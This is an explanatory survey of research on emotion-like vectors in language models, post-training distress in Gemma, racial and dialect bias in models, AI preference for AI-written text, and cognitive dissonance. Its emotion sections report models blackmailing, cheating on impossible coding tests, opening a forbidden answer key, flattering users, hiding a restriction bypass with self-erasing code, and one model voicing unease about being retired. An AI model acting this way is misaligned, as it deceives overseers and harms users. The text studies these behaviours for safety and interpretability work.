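These accounts disagree about whose emotions, if anyone's, an experiment on a model measures. But researchers can find emotion-like states and test their effects without settling that question.

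### How researchers extracted 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, including "blissful", "desperate", "jealous" and "worn out". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as someone finding their grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through what characters did, said, thought and physically sensed.

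The researchers turned these stories into vectors using the method from the first chapter. They used only the activations from the 50th token (a word or part of one) onwards, by which point the emotion should have been clear. The last step removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. The results held without this step, but the readings fluctuated more from token to token.

They tested the vectors on a large collection of other documents, and each vector responded most strongly to passages that illustrated its emotion. The vectors also responded to situations that implied an emotion. For example, the "guilty" vector activated in response to a user who had gone to a party and forgotten his mother's birthday.

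The most convincing check kept the wording of a message nearly constant. A user says that he has taken some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, for his back. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user feels great and asks for more. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although he was equally cheerful, so the model was responding to more than the emotional tone of his words.

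The vectors are also arranged in a familiar way. Fear lies close to anxiety, and joy points away from sadness. The dimension along which the vectors vary most correlates with how pleasant people rate the emotions, at 0.81 (1 is a perfect match, 0 is none and −1 is a perfect opposite). Another dimension correlates with how intense people rate them, at 0.66. Psychologists have long used these two dimensions to describe human emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the match surprising, since an analysis of the emotion words alone might produce something similar. The match is a good sign that the method worked, but weak evidence that the model has anything like emotions.

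### Effects on what the model prefers

To find out whether the vectors affect anything, the researchers first looked at the model's preferences. They asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. From the answers they calculated an Elo score for each activity.

Elo scores come from chess, where the gap between two players' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, if one player is ahead by d points, their expected share of the wins is

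1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player who is 200 points ahead should win about 76% of the time. In this experiment, an activity "wins" when the model chooses it. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors as it read the description. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

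To test whether the vectors affect preferences or only correlate with them, the researchers steered the model by adding a vector while it read half of the activities, leaving the other half unsteered. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities were equally attractive before steering, raising one by 212 points would make the model choose it about 77% of the time, and lowering it by 303 would make the model choose it about 15% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preference also tended to change it the most.

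The model chose between descriptions and didn't have to do what they described. The steering was also strong, with vectors half as large as the model's typical activity. In the tests of misconduct, vectors a tenth of that size changed what the model did.

### Effects on misconduct

The researchers had to run the blackmail tests described in the first chapter on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version is so likely to recognise the scenario as a test that it never blackmails anyone in it. This result is therefore weak evidence about how the final version would behave if it thought the situation was real.

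Another set of tests used programming tasks that no honest solution could complete. In one, the model had to write a function that added up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, but the fastest ordinary method took about five times as long. The test lists were evenly spaced, like 1, 2, 3, 4, so a simple formula could sum them almost instantly. A model could pass by checking only the first ten numbers and then applying the formula, but its function would give wrong answers for most real lists. The table shows how often the model used blackmail in one scenario, and how often it cheated on this task, when the researchers added or subtracted a vector one-twentieth the size of the model's typical activity.

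| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible tasks, cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers steered the model most strongly away from "desperate" to about 70% when they steered it most strongly towards "desperate". The researchers were suppressing "desperate" in the first case, so 5% is not the model's normal rate.

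Unsteered runs show a similar pattern. In the list task, "desperate" became more active as the model's attempts failed and less active once its cheat passed the tests. In six versions of the blackmail scenario, "desperate" tended to be more active in the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model began its reply.

Other emotions had less obvious effects. Increasing "angry" slightly led to more blackmail, but increasing it a lot made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model showed fewer moral doubts. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions did not always cause bad behaviour.

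Pleasant emotions can also do harm. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering the model toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, while suppressing these emotions made it harsher. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested that he was remembering the hits and forgetting the misses, but the model steered toward "loving" told him that he had a profound gift.

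The researchers stress that emotion is only one of many causes of such behaviour. Even so, the experiments meet the first chapter's definition of a functional emotion fairly well, because the researchers found a state, altered it, and saw the model's behaviour change much as a person's might.

### Where the likeness stops

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors in Claude represent whichever emotion matters for the words the model is reading or about to write. If Claude is helping a cheerful user write a story about a grieving widow, the vectors represent the widow's emotions during the story and may return to representing the Assistant's own reaction when it ends. The researchers found no state in Claude that lasts the way a person's sadness does. A person who gets terrible news in the morning is usually still sad in the afternoon, even while reading a cheerful email.

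The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state. They collected dialogues in which a speaker hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion. It was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

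The model can still behave consistently because it can look back at everything earlier in the conversation. If a user was rude ten messages ago, the model can work out the appropriate reaction again each time it writes. It can reconstruct a mood from the transcript, whereas a brain has to sustain one through continuous activity and chemistry. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore doubt that persistence is a fair test of whether a system like this has emotional states. They also acknowledge that their methods may have missed a lasting emotional state.

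The model has one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. It uses the same sets whether the speakers are a human and an AI or "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set is specific to the Assistant. People understand other people's emotions too, but their own have a special role in controlling what they do. In Claude, the Assistant's emotions control behaviour only because the model is writing the Assistant's lines. The model also has no heartbeat or hormones, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that it feels anything.

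### How post-training changes the emotions

The vectors seem to come from pretraining, but post-training affects when they are active. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the vectors' activity in Sonnet 4.5 and its base model just before each began a reply. Post-training had increased the activity of "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective", and decreased that of "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes were similar for neutral and upsetting questions, so they look like a general shift in temperament.

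The differences between the base and post-trained models were especially large when a user asked how Claude felt about the possibility of Anthropic retiring it. The base model answered that it had no strong fear of being shut down. The post-trained model said that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training against flattery and hostility may have made the character more sombre, which would mean the change was unintended.

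Post-training has had a stronger effect on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models from several companies questions and puzzles, some of them impossible, and rejected every answer. Another model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. The largest Gemma model's average score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 by the eighth attempt at an impossible puzzle. It apologised for "failing spectacularly", and some of its replies broke down into capital letters and rows of sad faces. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored 5 or higher. Google's Gemini models also showed distress but stayed coherent. For each of the other models, including Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo, fewer than 1% of conversations scored 5 or higher.

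The base models were much more alike than the post-trained ones. Soligo and colleagues gave both kinds of model the opening of a reply and let them finish it. When the opening was calm, post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of cases, its base model did in 2%, and post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did. So the ability to write like someone in despair comes from pretraining, but post-training determined how readily each assistant did it. The researchers could not identify which part of Gemma's training was responsible because Google has not released the details.

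The problem was easy to reduce. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, teaching it to prefer the calm reply in each pair to the frustrated one. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. Frustration also fell on questions unrelated to numbers, and the model's scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not decline.

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that penalising emotional language could teach a model to hide an emotional state rather than lose it. This doesn't seem to have happened in Gemma, since signs of negative emotion also fell in its internal activity. But the training was better at preventing distress than at ending it. When researchers started the retrained model in the middle of a breakdown, it remained highly distressed in 38% of continuations.

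The tendency is also easier to bring out in Gemma than in Qwen or OLMo. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used further training to draw out distress, while limiting how many parameters of a small add-on to the model could change. Changing 15–25% of these parameters produced as much distress as changing all of them in Gemma, but not in Qwen or OLMo.

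### Whether rejection and distress change behaviour

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, tested whether ordinary conversation can have effects similar to those of steering a model towards desperation. They gave Gemma either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then an opportunity to misbehave, such as by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65% of the time after the rejections and 49% after the neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from reading the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

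Gemma was more likely to break the rules when "frustration" or "desperation" was more active internally just before it had the opportunity, even after accounting for how many rejections it had received. The frustration visible in its text did not predict rule-breaking. Steering did not confirm that these internal states caused the misconduct. Adding "desperation" made misconduct slightly less common, by about the same amount as adding a random vector of the same size. Jhaveri and colleagues used only weak steering, so stronger steering might have had an effect.

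They also tested how Gemma responds to someone else's distress by having it talk to a user in crisis who never criticised its work. Its replies showed almost no frustration, averaging 0.6 out of 10, but activity along its internal "desperation" vector rose more than in any of the settings with rejection. The vector may have been representing the user's desperation rather than the Assistant's.

The researchers also gave the model a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's negative feelings. Its score for negative feelings rose most when a user kept dismissing its work and changing what he wanted. The score stayed high after the conversation turned neutral, even though the model's replies no longer showed frustration. The earlier messages were still in its context, so this doesn't necessarily mean that it had a lasting mood. Jhaveri and colleagues note that Gemma's self-reports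 match its internal states only weakly.

Some ways of making Gemma calmer also made it worse at catching errors. Training it to have a joyful personality reduced its frustration, but it then caught 25% of the errors that the researchers had planted in its work, down from 41%. One might expect this if negative states help a mind notice that something is wrong, as some theories in the previous chapter imply. But training on calmly worded solutions, along with practice at finding errors, reduced frustration without making the model worse at correcting mistakes, so Gemma apparently does not need despair to notice errors.

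### Replications in smaller models

Other researchers have found similar vectors in models that anyone can download. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared 21 emotions in twelve small models, a base and a post-trained version from each of six families. The emotions had nearly the same arrangement in five of the families, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Post-training barely changed this arrangement. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers can read emotions from base models as accurately as from post-trained ones. Both results support the claim that the representations come from pretraining.

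The arrangement of a model's emotion vectors depends on how they are extracted, though. Jeong extracted vectors from one model as it read emotional passages and again as it wrote them, and the two arrangements had a correlation of only 0.09. Two studies that both report a vector for "afraid" may therefore be measuring different things.

Steering has been harder to reproduce. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the first part of the Claude study on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The vectors detected unstated emotions, responded to changes in numbers and correlated with the model's preferences. But *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* reports that the effects of steering closely tracked these correlations with the opposite sign, so steering with emotions that went with preferred activities made the model prefer those activities less. Evidence that models represent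 emotions is therefore stronger and more general than evidence about what those representations cause.

### Whether these are only representations of words

The vectors in the Claude study represent more than emotion words, because the stories never named their emotions and the vectors responded to a change in a dose. A representation of a word would also not be expected to make a model cheat. This evidence counts against the simplest form of the objection that a model trained on text will have representations of emotion words, as it does of other words, and that these show nothing about the model itself.

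In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026), psychologists who study emotion, make a more careful version of the objection that doesn't require a machine to have feelings or a body. They argue that an emotion has two functions: it interprets a situation, then reorganises how the mind works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee. They think Claude partly performs the first function. On the second, they say the study shows changes in output but no change in attention, speed or motivation. They conclude that the vectors are abstract representations of emotional concepts rather than emotional states.

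They also find the vectors suspiciously consistent, because brain-imaging studies have not found a reliable pattern of activity for each human emotion, and one person's fear can look different in the brain from one occasion to the next. But each of Claude's vectors is an average over 1,200 stories, which can be stable even if the individual cases vary a great deal. Even if Claude's emotions are more uniform than people's, that would be a difference in how they work, and they could still serve the same function.

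The point about reorganisation is stronger, but later evidence partly answers it. Goldenberg and Gross are right that each step of the model's computation has a fixed structure, but which earlier words the model draws on depends on its current activations, so an emotion vector could redirect its attention. Anthropic reports that steering a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, with negative emotions made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, while positive emotions had the opposite effect. This is close to a change in the speed of decisions. Nobody has yet found the sustained change that Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

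Peiris (2026) interprets the same report differently in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. On this view, the model represents situations, such as running out of options or having a clear path ahead, and continues them in the way its training text makes likely. People use emotional words to describe such situations, so a vector for "desperate" partly represents having no way out. Peiris points out that steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait, made Mythos Preview cautious in much the same way as steering towards "paranoid". Steering towards either might simply put the model into a situation that calls for care.

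Peiris also describes a model attempting an impossible proof. Its "desperate" activity rose as it struggled and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" activity then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers this anomalous if the vectors are emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But satisfaction depends on what a person believes, so a student can be satisfied with a wrong proof. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating in the Claude study, the steered model should have sounded desperate. But many desperate people sound composed.

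The two readings are hard to separate completely because human emotions are also responses to kinds of situation. A state that arises when there is no way out and makes extreme measures more likely does much of what desperation does. Tests with other vectors can still show whether the emotional label is too broad. Jhaveri and colleagues review an experiment by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), who steered models along a direction for pain. Models that had almost never harmed the user then chose to do so 25–75% of the time, even when they gained nothing by it. A fear vector of the same size had no such effect, so the result depended on something more specific than an unpleasant state.

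The difference between the two interpretations matters most for safety. If emotions drive misconduct, developers could monitor a model for desperation and step in when it rises. If situations drive it, a model could do something dangerous in a situation that people don't usually describe in emotional terms, and monitoring for desperation would not detect it. Mythos Preview sometimes hid what it had done, in one case by writing code that erased itself after getting around a restriction. Anthropic's report analyses these episodes with other tools and gives no emotion readings for them. Peiris proposes taking those readings. If they were flat while the model's representations of concealment were strongly active, monitoring emotions would not be enough to catch a model that deceives people calmly.

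## How language models acquire human prejudices

Language models acquired stereotypes by learning from what people had written. Jeffery had expected machines to form stereotypes less directly, because they would need to predict people. Others had hoped that thinking machines would be free of racism and sexism, because these prejudices seemed to belong to creatures with tribes and rivals.

Every regularity in a text can help a model predict it, including those that come from prejudice. Suppose a model has to predict the word after "The nurse took off" in a story. If most of the nurses in its training text are women, "her" is a better guess than "his", and training strengthens that guess. If the text often describes some group as lazy, training strengthens that association in the same way. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, stated the general conclusion in the title of a blog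 post, *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language corpora*.

### Measuring prejudice in word statistics

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) tested for such biases using GloVe, a system much simpler than a chatbot. GloVe learns from web text to represent each word as a list of numbers, called a word embedding. Words with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

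Researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test for people. In the original, people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Many are quicker when a marginalised group shares a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, even if they sincerely believe in equality.

GloVe has no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues measured the similarity between words instead. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. To test whether men's names are closer to career words and women's names to family words, they would first calculate for each name *w*

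s(w) = average similarity of w to the career words − average similarity of w to the family words

The effect size is then

d = (average s of the men's names − average s of the women's names) / standard deviation of s across all the names

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. Here is an example with made-up similarities and only four names:

| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | s |
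|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Paul | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Amy | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Lisa | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The men's names average 0.06 and the women's −0.02, a gap of 0.08. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation, about 0.057, gives an effect size (d) of about 1.4. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect.

A large effect can still be due to chance. To check, researchers reassign the names to the two groups in every possible way and count how often the gap is at least as large as the original. Four names can be assigned in six ways, two of which give a gap of 0.08, so this result would be weak evidence of bias. Real tests use more words, but *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises them because their lists are usually still small and many studies include no neutral words for comparison.

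Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had found in people. Some were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects, while others concerned race and gender. The associations between gender and occupation accurately reflected who did which jobs. The researchers suggested that people might acquire such biases merely through exposure to everyday language. Solomon, the farm boy from the first chapter, formed his view of women partly this way, from the books in his local library.

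*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes prejudices people openly express with associations they may not know they have, because both affect what people write. This distinction became important once developers began training models to reject open prejudice.

### Unbiased when asked directly

Base models reproduce people's stereotypes and also their loyalty to their own groups. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having them complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did. A base model belongs to no group, so it was presumably continuing the text as a member of the group might.

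Post-training has clearly changed how models answer direct questions. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on questions that tempt people to guess from a stereotype, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough. When there was too little information to tell, GPT-4 gave that as its answer 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

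The researchers then tested GPT-4 and seven other models indirectly, using more than 33,000 prompts about 21 stereotypes. In one test, a model had to write one of two names or labels after each word in a list. The score was

share of the first group's words that fit the stereotype + share of the second group's words that fit it − 1

A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 1 means the model sorted every word to match the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were humanities and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so it scored 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. When it sorted 16 pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it assigned every pleasant word to "white" and every unpleasant word to "black", for a score of 1.

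This test may exaggerate the prejudice. A model that has to assign "wedding" to either Julia or Ben can base its choice only on a stereotype, and may respond as if the exercise calls for one. "Black" is also a colour with gloomy associations unrelated to race. The bias was weaker but still present when the prompts used African names instead.

Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. In one test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Giving Julia the wedding workshop once would not be a problem, but GPT-4 tended to do so repeatedly. It was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive one. Across the eight models, the researchers found biased decisions for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The models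 refused to answer in only about 20% of the decision tests.

The bias was much smaller when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported that GPT-4 approved of female students studying science about 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. So the stereotype seems to work mainly as a tie-breaker. That could still matter a great deal in hiring, where employers often compare candidates who are about equally good.

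The earlier version also reports that GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its decision may have been influenced by the list it had just written.

### Judging people by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for racial prejudice without mentioning race. The researchers used tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the standard version begins "I am so happy". They asked twelve versions of five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, what the writer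 was like.

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly favoured the words "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, its top words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Psychologists have asked Americans about their stereotypes of African Americans since 1933, and the models' hidden stereotypes, which appeared in their responses to dialect, were most like those of 1933 but even more negative on average.

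Prejudice against any unusual English could have produced the same result, so the researchers also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with errors. They concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not fully explain their findings.

They also staged imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet the defendant had written. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the preprint of the same study, reports that the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the dialect writers and 22.8% of the standard English writers. Any consistent difference is a bias, because a tweet's grammar has no bearing on whether its author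 committed murder. The percentages do not predict real verdicts, however, since no court would decide a case this way.

To see what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives each model favoured from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
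| Asked about writers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change is large, and the second is small enough to be chance. The two models also differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain all of the first change. Hofmann and colleagues think that developers removed the racism they knew about, by filtering training text and rewarding better answers, but that almost nobody was looking for prejudice against a dialect.

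The paper describes the feedback as teaching models to conceal their racism, which suggests that the models know their real opinions and hide them. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that training changed the models' answers to one kind of question but not to another. In that case the models have inconsistent beliefs, like the smoker who knows that low-tar cigarettes are no safer but recommends them to her brother.

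Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. But developers can still train away only the prejudices they think to test for, which is the reason for the gap.

### Prejudices that a model learns for itself

A model could also acquire prejudices that don't come from human text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models can develop new biases when they learn from their own decisions.

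Suppose a model hires engineers from two groups that are equally good at the job. By chance, the first engineer it hires from the first group does well, and the first one from the second group does badly. If it then hires only from the first group, it will keep getting examples of successful engineers from that group but no evidence that the second group is just as good. Each decision looks reasonable given the model's data, and the model doesn't dislike either group.

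People can form stereotypes in the same way, for example by avoiding a neighbourhood after one bad experience there. This prejudice arises because a mind can try only so many things, so carefully filtering the training text would not prevent it. It also partly fits Allport's definition. The model might correct its generalisation if it met contrary evidence, but its own choices keep it from meeting that evidence.

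### Favouring text by AI

Another bias concerns AI itself. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers and films. Each pair was the same item described twice, once by a person and once by a language model. The researchers showed each pair in both orders. They also asked a small group of people to choose, without telling them who had written each description. The table shows how often the models and the people chose the item with the AI's description.

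| Item | GPT-4's text, people choosing | GPT-4's text, models choosing | GPT-3.5's text, people choosing | GPT-3.5's text, models choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

If the AI's descriptions were simply better, people should have liked them as much as the models did. People did like GPT-3.5's film summaries as much, but the models liked the AI's product descriptions far more than people did. The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

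A later analysis suggests that this is not the loyalty to one's own group that Hu and colleagues found in base models, though it looks similar. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often, after adjusting for how much the judges as a whole liked each model's text and how much each judge liked AI text in general. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The study would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points, but it could have missed one of two or three.

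The models therefore seem to have similar preferences in prose. Żatuchin cites evidence that models give higher ratings to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. AI prose is predictable to other AIs, so a model could prefer it without recognising its author or having any opinion of human beings. Laurito and colleagues leave open whether some of the effect is ordinary social bias, since human writing often contains signs of class or nationality that AI prose lacks.

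This preference could harm people even if it involves no hostility. If companies use AI to select suppliers or job applicants, someone who writes their own application may lose to an equally good candidate who paid for a model to write theirs. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of using the model a "gate tax".

Other experiments have found that models do favour their own answers when they act as judges. Żatuchin reviews this work, which began in 2024, and describes the effect as real but small, varied and mostly a matter of style. In one of the studies, Chen and colleagues found that rewriting both answers in the same style reduced the preference by a third to a half.

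### Errors of reasoning

People also make systematic mistakes unrelated to social groups, such as the framing effect, in which the wording of the options affects their decision. Patients may accept an operation with a 90% survival rate but refuse one with a 10% death rate, although the two rates mean the same thing. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) gave three models 230 pairs of positively and negatively worded questions and found that positive wording swayed them. One language model wrote the questions and another judged whether the answers conflicted, so some pairs may have differed in more than their wording.

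Models now mostly avoid some famous human errors. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people first say that the ball costs 10 cents. Current models reliably give the right answer, 5 cents. They can work through the arithmetic in writing before they reply, and the puzzle and its solution appear many times in their training text.

Other biases are more extreme in models than in people. People associate "black" with unpleasant words too, but Bai and colleagues note that they do so less consistently than GPT-4 did. The order of options can also strongly affect a model's choice. In the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, GPT-3.5 chose the second of two film summaries about 90% of the time in one run, while Llama 3.1 chose the first of two product descriptions 92% of the time in another. These preferences were less consistent than a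 person's settled prejudice would be. The same model might show no such preference on another day, and in one case GPT-3.5's rate of choosing the first summary rose from 11% to 49% between two runs on the same day.

### Whether a model is easier to correct than a person

In some ways, correcting a model's prejudices should be easier than correcting a person's. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing only a name, whereas a person would soon notice what they were testing. Once developers find a bias, they can adjust the model's parameters, and the correction reaches everyone who uses it. A model may also lack people's motives for defending their prejudices, such as wanting to feel superior or to keep a privilege.

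In direct tests, OpenAI's models went from describing African Americans slightly negatively in GPT-3 to strongly positively in GPT-3.5, but their hidden associations barely changed. Americans' stated views of African Americans also became more positive over the eight decades to 2012, while their behaviour changed less. Hofmann and colleagues also found that larger models showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more prejudice against African American English, so making models more capable did not solve the problem. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites further evidence that correcting open bias can leave hidden bias in place.

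Developers also cannot rely on a model to find its own prejudices. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own answers, it missed most of the bias in them. Asking a model to explain a decision may not help either, because its stated reasons can leave out what caused the answer.

Changing a model's goal may reduce its bias more than appealing to its principles. In hiring experiments by Wu and colleagues, telling models to be fair had little effect, but promising them a bonus for diverse hiring made them far less biased. The bonus gave them a reason to try people from every group and so discover that their first impressions were wrong. A company can also offer human managers such a bonus, though rewriting a model's instructions is much easier.

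Removing every trace of a stereotype from a model might also leave it unable to recognise that stereotype, as Bai and colleagues point out. It could not then explain to a student why a joke was insulting, or warn an employer that an advertisement would put women off. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan recommends treating biases as part of the language and setting explicit rules about which ones a system may act on. Many people deal with their own prejudices this way, by knowing the stereotype and declining to use it. But someone has to foresee where such rules will be needed, and nobody had written one for dialect.

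It is less clear how stubborn these prejudices are in Allport's sense. The models in the imaginary trials had only a piece of writing to judge from, so the trials could not show whether a good alibi would have outweighed the dialect. A model may well revise its judgment of a person when it gets better evidence. But its parameters stay fixed after training, so unless it keeps a record, it will judge the next person with the same associations. It might have to be corrected again in every conversation, whereas Solomon learned that he had been wrong after meeting capable women once.

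## Whether language models show cognitive dissonance

GPT-4 described African Americans warmly when researchers asked about them, but it described people who wrote in African American English harshly. A person who noticed such a contradiction in themselves might feel cognitive dissonance and try to relieve it by judging the writers more kindly or finding an excuse for the harshness. Psychologists have studied dissonance since Leon Festinger published a book on it in 1957, and in 2024 researchers tried one of the standard experiments on a language model.

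### Festinger's ratio

Festinger's theory deals with the things a person knows or believes about themselves and the world. Two of these are dissonant if one of them, taken alone, would suggest the opposite of the other. "I smoke" is dissonant with "smoking causes cancer", for example. Festinger held that the amount of dissonance depends on how much of what a person knows counts against what they are doing:

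dissonance = D / (D + C)

D is the total importance of the beliefs that clash with the behaviour, and C is the total importance of the beliefs that fit it.

Suppose a smoker gives the danger to her health a weight of 6 and her enjoyment a weight of 4. Her dissonance is 6 / (6 + 4), or 0.6. She then decides that smoking keeps her slim, and gives that a weight of 5. Her dissonance falls to 6 / (6 + 4 + 5), or 0.4, although she thinks smoking is as dangerous as before. If she also played down the danger, lowering its weight to 2, her dissonance would fall to 2 / (2 + 4 + 5), or about 0.18.

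Psychologists have no instrument for measuring these weights, so they cannot use the formula to calculate how uncomfortable a particular smoker will be. But they can test its prediction that people with better reasons for acting against a belief will feel less dissonance and have less need to change the belief.

Festinger and James Carlsmith tested this in 1959. Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as giving 48 pegs a quarter turn over and over. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. An interviewer then asked the students how enjoyable they had found the tasks, on a scale from −5 to 5. Students who had not told the lie gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who got $20 averaged −0.05, and those who got $1 averaged 1.35.

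The smaller payment changed more minds. According to Festinger, $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so it reduced dissonance in the same way as the smoker's belief about her weight. The students who got $1 had no such excuse, but they could feel better by deciding that the pegs had been fairly interesting. In an induced compliance experiment like this one, psychologists lead people to argue or act against their own view and then measure that view.

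### Inferring an attitude from an act

Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that people often work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would, from what they did and the circumstances, and that this explained the result rather than discomfort. An onlooker who hears a student praise the tasks for $20 learns little about the student's opinion, because most people would say it for that much money. If the student says it for $1, the onlooker can conclude that he probably means it. Bem thought the student draws the same conclusion about himself. When Bem described the experiment to people who had not taken part, their guesses about the students' opinions followed the same pattern as the students' own ratings.

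Other psychologists looked for evidence that the discomfort was real. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave people a placebo before asking them to write an essay against their own view. Those who expected the pill to make them tense did not change their minds, apparently because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Bem's theory does not easily explain this, because a pill that causes tension is no evidence about a person's opinions.

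*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) lists this experiment among several with only about 20 people in each group. Small experiments often produce striking results that larger ones fail to reproduce, so the researchers organised the largest test of the theory so far.

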